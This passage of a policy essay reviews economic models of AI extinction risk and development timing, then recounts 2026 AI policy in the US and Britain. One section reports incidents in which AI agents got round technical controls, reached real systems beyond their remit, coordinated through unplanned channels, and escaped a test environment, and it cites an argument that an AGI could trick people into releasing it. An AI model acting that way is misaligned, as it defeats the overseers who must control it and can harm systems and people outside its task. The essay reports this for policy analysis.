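| 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Under logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1), society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. At *γ* = 2, it stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer. Economists commonly use values of *γ* between 1 and 2, which produce most of the outcomes between these two. At 1.5, the same formula gives about eight years and an 8% risk of extinction.

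If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g* ÷ *δ* is 5. That is less than *v*, which is 6, so society should not run the AI at all, whatever the value of *γ*. The threshold is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the danger of AGI precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that threshold.

Poorer people have more to gain. In a country with half of American consumption, *v* would be 2.5 at *γ* = 2, and the formula would favour running the AI for about five years even at a 2% risk. But a gamble that made sense for that country would also expose richer people elsewhere to the risk of extinction, and they would have refused it.

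### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI, and asks how high that risk can be before adoption stops being worthwhile. This time he also lets AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
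|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

At *γ* = 2, infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only two percentage points, while longer lives raise it by 24. Well-being has an upper limit, so extra consumption soon adds little to it, whereas extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

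A simple calculation explains most of the effect. Jones discounts future well-being at 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 times. Society can therefore accept a 25% chance of losing everything without lowering expected well-being, even before counting any gain in consumption.

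When Jones lowers the discount rate so that the distant future counts for much more, the acceptable risk rises above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because many future generations would also live longer. If AI does not lengthen lives, the lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, as one would expect.

Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of losing everyone as equivalent to losing 10% of the population for certain. Many people think extinction is worse, because it would also end everything that later generations might have done. He also leaves out the possibility of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include such pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error that had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

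### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones later asked how much society should pay to make AI safer if it is coming anyway (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, 2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He does not think that response was optimal, but many experts believe AI is at least as dangerous. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

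What society should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's formula multiplies three numbers:

- the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, which he cautiously puts at 0.01;
- the risk itself, 1%;
- the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption.

The result is 1.8%, roughly the share of GDP to spend each year. A fuller version of the model gives 15.8%. It assumes that the risk is 1% at the end of ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If the risk is 0.5%, the model gives 8.3%. Jones also drew the uncertain inputs at random many times and found an average above 8%, with at least 1% justified in most cases. None of these figures includes the welfare of future generations.

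One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, more than twice the yearly spending that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate. Safety researchers probably could not use that much money well at short notice, since there are few of them and training more takes years. But current public budgets, such as the £15 million that Britain first put into its Alignment Project, are so much smaller that Jones's estimate could be a hundred times too high and still support spending more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that a rational person would spend heavily on reducing the risk, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI at all.

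### Option value

Delaying a project that looks good can be worthwhile if people will know more later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for the development of wild land. Nobody can restore a valley once it has been flooded for a reservoir, so an owner who leaves it wild can still choose later whether to build. Economists call the value of keeping that choice "option value".

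An invented two-period example shows how this applies to AGI. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AGI is safe. If it is safe, building it now yields 30 in the first period and 100 in the second. If it is dangerous, building it causes an irreversible loss of 500. Building now has an expected value of 0.9 × 130 − 0.1 × 500 = 67, and never building is worth 0, so a government with only these two choices would build.

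Now suppose the government can wait one period and find out whether AGI is safe. It then builds AGI only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. Waiting without learning anything would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so the option value is 50. Even if the government might not learn the answer, waiting is better than building now as long as the chance of learning it is above 54%.

Abstaining can be irreversible too. A temporary ban might become permanent, specialists might leave the field for good, and deaths during the wait cannot be undone. If there is a 30% chance that the opportunity disappears in the first period, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 90 = 63, and building now is better. If the opportunity disappears because a careless rival builds AGI first, waiting is worth even less. Winter and Bullock use the same reasoning to urge governments to prepare for regulation without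 yet imposing much of it.

### Why greater promise can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They model a new technology that grows faster than the old one and that any sector can adopt. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's power, since a more capable system does more harm when someone misuses it.

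Society learns how dangerous the technology is by watching whether a disaster occurs. The paper's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20% to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. The best policy in the model is therefore to let the sectors with the least potential for harm adopt first and the others follow as confidence in the technology's safety grows.

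In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should take about 40 years if output from the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so a stream of output growing by 2.6% is worth about 71 times its first year, and waiting a year loses about 1.4% of the total. At 3.8% growth, the stream is worth 500 times its first year, and waiting a year loses only 0.2%. An irreversible disaster would cause a stream of damage, and faster growth increases its total by the same proportion. Adoption should therefore be slower when growth is faster, because the loss from waiting is smaller relative to the harm it might avoid.

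This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The model also works only for growth below the discount rate, so it does not cover the 10% growth that Jones considers.

The model's most important assumption for AGI is that evidence about the danger arrives at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. But if people learn mainly by building and using AI, as opponents of exclusion argue, they learn much less by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help society learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

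They also find that companies adopt too quickly, because each bears only part of the harm it might cause. A tax on using the technology in each sector could correct this, if the government knew enough to set it. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the sectors where it is most dangerous until the risk had fallen.

### Why faster growth can reduce the total risk

Acemoglu and Lensman treat the old technology as safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, point out that the world already has nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. They call the danger of living with such technology "state risk". This risk builds up over time, so a society that stopped developing would face it forever and eventually succumb.

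Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage before it develops good defences. If the stage lasts 50 years and the risk is 0.2% a year, the total risk is about 9.5%. If the world developed twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the total risk would be about 4.9%. The faster world would spend less time with each threat, though it might seem more dangerous at the time because new threats would appear sooner.

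This argument depends on defences eventually arriving, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect them. Safety is a luxury, so a poor society spends its money on food and accepts dangerous technology. As it grows richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, which makes it willing to spend more on safety. If *γ* is above 1, a government that balances consumption against safety sensibly will let the risk rise at first and later push it towards zero. They call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

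Their simulation sets *γ* at 1.5 and today's risk at 0.1% a year. In it, the risk peaks about 25 years from now and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This argument fits AGI badly if most of AGI's danger comes from creating it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this danger "transition risk". If each risky experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, doing the same experiments sooner does not change the total risk. If crowding experiments makes each one more dangerous, speed increases the total risk unless governments respond with enough extra caution. In a later version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that the safest growth rate may in that case be finite, but remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in that version's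 abstract that the safest rate "may easily be high".

A participant in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if the coming peak in existential risk is very high. A world where the risk stayed at 0.1% a year would take almost 700 years to reach a cumulative risk of 50%. Someone who thinks AGI is that dangerous could reasonably want to spend a century or two preparing for it, though a world that stopped growing might also stop getting better at safety.

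The model is an even weaker argument for an AGI programme because it assumes that all technology speeds up together. It does not describe a government that pushes AGI ahead while vaccines and computer security develop at their usual pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that favouring protective technologies may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace. They also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger, but concede that other researchers think the actual response is far from optimal.

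### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

In "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom counted future people and put safety far ahead of speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he does the calculation for people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will kill them a little later.

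He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life. That death rate corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then increase the average person's expected years of life if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

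Even if the risk is low enough that launching at once is better than never launching, waiting might be better still, because safety research might reduce the risk in the meantime. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the danger is very high and safety work is slow. A long wait helps little if safety research moves very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because the risk barely falls. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) had used a similar trade-off and found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational. It also found that selfish actors would accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might encourage them to gamble earlier.

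The result depends on how much each year of waiting reduces the risk and how many people die in that year, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch is 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. With 40 years of life expectancy and a constant death rate, as Bostrom assumes, 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting one year reduces the risk by five percentage points, while the 2.5% who die lose a 50% chance of a very long life, so waiting is worthwhile. After almost nine years the risk is down to 20%. Another year would then save 2% of people from catastrophe, but 2% who would have survived a launch would die in the meantime, so it is time to launch.

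But a constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's figure of about 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The rate is that low because most people are still far from old age. Using it in the same calculation can roughly double the wait, to about 18 years, or somewhat less because today's population would be ageing.

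Bostrom's more detailed models include a pause after developers can build AGI but before they deploy it. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the real system. In many scenarios the best plan is to become able to build AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, deploying early if it passes and waiting if it fails is better than setting a fixed date.

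People would choose different launch dates. The old and the sick have the least time to wait, and the poor have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without AGI could favour a much later one, since more people would then survive a 50-year wait. Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, though narrower AI might help produce it.

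The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI. In *full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he would gain more from speed than most people. A critic on the forum LessWrong complained that Bostrom states conclusions as facts when they follow only from unusual assumptions, above all that future generations don't count. Someone replied that voters and governments seldom give much weight to people living centuries from now, or even to foreigners.

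That reply is fair about politics, but it does not show that the assumption is right. Bostrom himself writes in a preface to the online version that deciding which timeline is best overall would require weighing other important factors. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as coming too early, pushing the work into military programmes, or becoming a permanent ban.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

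The delays in Bostrom's model depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can guarantee without knowing that rate. The regulator wants to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival does not catch up.

Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The final model is 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. That takes about 17 months if every chip is assigned to safety. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay, so it cannot keep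 its promises on both danger and delay if safety research is less than 57% as productive as expected.

One policy that can keep them is for the company to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then resume development. Because computing power quadruples in a year, the company can then develop at its original speed with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, though customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

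Gan's figures are judgements about a possible future, and the rival in his model never reacts. But he identifies a question that researchers could start to answer, which is how much a month of research improves safety. Better evidence on this would help a government decide whether a pause was worthwhile.

### What the models can tell a ministry

The models disagree partly because they compare different things.

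| Model | What it weighs | What it implies | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, on running AI | Growth against extinction | Anything from never to 40 years | How quickly extra consumption loses value; whether AI lengthens lives |
| Jones, on spending | Consumption now against survival | Usually at least 1% of GDP a year | How much safety money can buy |
| Arrow and Fisher | Acting now against knowing more | Wait if learning is likely | The chance of learning, and of losing the opportunity |
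| Acemoglu and Lensman | Output against irreversible damage | Adopt gradually | Whether the damage would exceed the output |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Existing dangers against new ones | Keep growing, often fast | Whether danger comes from having technology or creating it |
| Bostrom | Death from AI against ordinary death | Reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly | Whether only living people count; how much life AI adds |
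| Gan | Catastrophe against falling behind | Safety research first, then development | How productive safety research is |

Most of these models address when to use or launch AI, or how fast to develop it, not whether a government should fund AGI research. A ministry could accept Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption and still fund research immediately, because research may provide the knowledge that makes waiting worthwhile. It could also accept Bostrom's case for speed and fund nothing, because companies are already spending far more than it could.

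A few economists study research itself. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reviews growth models in which richer societies shift research towards safety, and finds some support for them in the rising share of research that goes to health. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models a choice between two lines of research and finds that making developers liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability is useful for ordinary accidents, but a company could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and no one would be left to sue after human extinction.

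To use any of these models, a ministry would need to know how much its own grants would change the speed of AI progress or the chance of catastrophe. Jones's 10% growth and 1% risk describe AI as a whole, and one country's grants might change either figure too little to detect. The models are therefore more useful for deciding whether to support a worldwide pause, or how much to spend on safety, than for deciding whether to fund AGI research.

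## June to December 2026: governments decide

Nobody has measured some of the quantities that the economists' models depend on, such as how quickly safety research reduces the danger, so governments had to make decisions in the second half of 2026 without knowing them. The American and British governments let capability research continue and did not adopt the bans on superintelligence that some of their legislators proposed.

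### The American order of June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. In it, he attributes America's lead in AI partly to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The order mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

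The executive order addresses the danger of hacking. Federal agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

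The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies find and repair software flaws together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. One clause of the order states that the section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

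The government took inexpensive measures without waiting for proof of a disaster, which is the kind of precaution the Rio Declaration describes. But the NSA's threshold covers only cyber ability, so a model that could automate AI research but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The 30-day period is also tied to a model's release, and a company may use a model internally for months before that. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but they don't have to.

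### The summer's incidents

Over the summer several developers reported that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had gone beyond what their operators intended. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, described these incidents to Parliament on 7 September. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute among the organisations that reported them. Some agents got round technical controls or reached real systems they were not supposed to touch. Others coordinated through unplanned channels or tried to get people to act for them, and one agent broke out of an isolated test environment.

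Narayan also gave reasons not to read too much into the incidents. All of them happened during testing or development, in some cases after testers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Some agents had been given impossible tasks, and some had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting as if they were after they reached the real internet. He thought existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

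If he is right, the incidents point more to carelessness than to uncontrollable machines, which favours research under strict conditions over a ban. But the AI Security Institute employs specialists in dangerous models and still had an incident, which suggests that good containment is harder to achieve than to recommend. Narayan also told Parliament that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards, so ordinary defences were not enough to keep the agents out.

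Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an AGI in a secure laboratory could trick people into releasing it. The agent that broke out did not need to trick anyone, because it found a software flaw that nobody had known about. A government that assumes secure laboratories will work should therefore be less confident than it was in the spring. That assumption is why the worst case under strict conditions was only −10 in the earlier example.

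Under the American framework, government access shortly before release would have come too late for incidents that occurred during development.

Some company leaders publicly supported slowing down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote an essay on pacing AI development. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), he asked the US government for a narrow waiver of competition law so that companies could hold safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Whatever the merits of the case, it shows that leaving the pace to the companies is difficult, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and companies that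 agree to slow down together risk a lawsuit.

### Britain spends on defences

In his statement of 7 September, Narayan also said he wanted Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". He warned that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security if its capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it. In May the AI Security Institute had reported that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase each year.

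The government committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a team that responds to incidents with AI agents. It was also spending £210 million on the cyber security of public services and £90 million over three years on that of the wider economy. A bill already planned would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to manage cyber threats, including those involving AI. The AI Security Institute stopped the activity that had led to its own incident, published an investigation, and began to tighten its limits on internet access.

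Most of these measures would help Britain withstand or recover from an AI that escaped human control, and none would restrict capability research. The sums are also small by the standard of Charles Jones, who calculated that spending at least 1% of American GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk was justified in most cases. The same share of British GDP would be about £30 billion, some 260 times the £115 million.

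Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had already asked Narayan about new legal requirements. Her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether he was considering them or whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after an incident in July. Narayan's statement three days later promised only to consider whether to clarify or strengthen protections through existing security frameworks, a planned code of practice or technical guidance.

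Over the next five weeks, Narayan alternated between reassurance and alarm. In a letter to another committee on 23 September, he kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that five days later he responded to a former Anthropic researcher's warning by saying that the risks had grown. At the start of October, he complained of too much gloom in Parliament and called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (Politics Home, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

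Narayan defended his approach with a historical comparison in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He argued that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with just four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's hundred or more technical specialists.

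The comparison supports legislation as well as his case for expertise. The inspectors of 1833 had a new Factory Act to enforce and the power to enter mills, while the institute had depended on companies to let it test their models. Narayan promised in the same speech to "legislate wherever necessary".

### A British bill to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted Parliament to legislate immediately. On 8 September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. Such bills seldom pass without the government's support, because it controls most of the Commons' time.

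Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November.

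In his October speech, Narayan gave a reason to doubt that Britain could protect itself alone. Developers openly distribute increasingly capable models, he said, and these "make it impossible to be an isolated island". If a foreign company publishes a model's weights, anyone in Britain can download them, whatever British developers are allowed to build.

This is a good argument against relying on a national ban. A ban on operating superintelligence in Britain would be hard to enforce against someone with a downloaded copy, and it would not protect British hospitals from a system running abroad. But the argument is weaker against the bill's ban on development. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain does a larger share of frontier research than most countries of its size. A British ban might delay AGI noticeably, unless DeepMind moved its researchers to California, which it could probably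 do within months.

The signatories had also anticipated the argument by asking for an international agreement as well as a national ban. Narayan said that no single country could deal with these challenges, and that Burnham had made AI a central subject of the G20 presidency. Both sides therefore agreed that Britain could not solve the problem alone, but they disagreed about whether a country that wants a worldwide prohibition should first adopt its own. President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 is an encouraging precedent for going first, since most countries signed a treaty against them within a few years, although the Soviet Union violated it.

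### The Sanders and Casar bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed a ban on superintelligence, in a bill that includes a pause and a new federal department. The bill uses the idea of "precursor characteristics", features that mark a system as a step towards superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in *Time*, connects the bills in the two countries to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

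A list of precursors would give inspectors something to look for, which the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence did not. But the most important precursors are also commercially valuable. One obvious candidate for the list is the ability to do AI research, which the leading companies already use their models for. Including it would extend the ban to AGI research and some current products, but leaving it out could let a company get close to superintelligence before anyone had grounds to intervene.

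As researchers learned more, a new department could update the list faster than a legislature could. But it would have to hire people who understood frontier models, and most of them would come from the companies it would be restraining.

### The order of 29 September

While legislators debated whether to ban superintelligence, President Trump ordered US agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". He proposed renaming the technology at the UN General Assembly in September, arguing that "artificial" made it sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that he then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

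On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House summarized the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the White House justified the change by saying the old name implied that the tools merely copied human thinking.

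The order did not change the law. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), "SI" covers whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already defines as AI, which is a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the term "AI" unless someone amends them.

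Before Trump signed the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean something else. The overlap could cause trouble in legislation, because a bill to ban superintelligence would also cover email-sorting software under the executive branch's usage. Drafters can avoid this by defining the term in each bill. Speeches are harder to interpret. When Narayan said in October that the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", he could have meant either that machines would soon surpass people or only that AI was important.

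The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "SI" and any changes to the existing definition of AI. He does not appear to have published a definition by early December, although he may have submitted one privately. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only advanced systems, laws that authorise research and standards for AI in general might need amending. If it adopted a broad one, American law would have no separate word for superintelligence in the older sense.

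### Why "SI research" is ordinary AI funding

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, changed its website to comply. According to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, the agency "has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s" and now spends over $700 million a year. NSF is not using the term in its usual sense, which is machines that far exceed people in intelligence.

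The money still funds basic research in computing, the use of AI in other sciences, studies of AI's economic and social effects, and training. The agency's National AI Research Institutes have kept their name, and the website's link to funding in "SI" opens a search for "artificial intelligence".

Some of this work could still help to produce AGI, but the new label doesn't show how much. Anyone comparing countries' spending on AGI should therefore leave out the $700 million unless they can identify the relevant grants. Otherwise, they will wrongly imply that the United States has a public superintelligence programme.

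### The White House accord

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed a two-page agreement with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

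- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether people fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The accord improves on the June framework in one respect, because it covers training, when the summer's incidents occurred, as well as deployment. It also covers biological and chemical threats. But each company's auditors report to its own board, and the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

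Unlike the teams in the racing model, the six companies could use outside audits to check one another's safety promises if they shared enough of the results, though they have commercial reasons to withhold them. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the lawsuit of 18 September gave them a legal reason to be careful in any meeting.

The administration's reasons were consistent throughout. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Kratsios had told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international bodies that could constrain innovation.

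A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that Clayton shares the leadership with three other officials and that the body has no statutory powers. It could coordinate agencies that already have powers, but it could not order a company to stop a training run.

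### Three proposals before Congress

Members of Congress wanted to go beyond voluntary measures. By 4 December they had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

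| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some harm, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

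A regulator that is short of staff or unsure will let a model out if the government has to act to block it, but will keep the model waiting if the developer needs approval first. Schiff's bill therefore comes closer to the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle. But the burden of proof applies only to release, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

Evaluators inside the companies might notice such a model, so the SAFE AI Act is the best suited of the three to the danger Peter Barnett described in "The Closing Window". The evaluators could also let the government know early how much AI research the models were doing.

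The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Liability would suit incidents like those of the summer, which had identifiable victims and limited damage. It would do much less to deter a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

The power to limit how fast capabilities grow is the closest any of the three comes to addressing the economists' question about pace. To use it, a regulator would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily game. A broad test like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues would be a start. But a model might become much better at AI research, the improvement a regulator would most want to detect, while its overall score barely rose.

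Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling at the rate Britain's AI Security Institute found in May, it would be about 12 times as great by then.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

International agreement went no further than voluntary promises. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

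The United States and China did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, although both had joined the White House accord six weeks earlier. A company that signed only the White House accord has promised to have its controls audited, but it has not promised to warn foreign governments when something goes wrong. Shared alerts would probably be the more useful of the two Paris promises, because an agent that escapes its controls in one country can reach computers in another within seconds.

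On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Two months earlier, Kratsios had rejected new international governance structures. A framework without the United States could still set standards for its members, but its overseers could not verify what happens in most of the world's leading AI laboratories.

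### The forecasts of November

Forecasts reported in November left less time for any of these plans. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, reports that all of its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the earliest of their forecasts gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

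These are judgements, and the AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. A forecast that moves by two years in a few months could move back. But even a government that only partly accepts the forecasts has reason to worry about its timetable. Britain's G20 presidency lasts through 2027, and Guterres's deadline falls in November of that year. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Governments could meet all these dates and still find that AI had taken over much of AI research by then.

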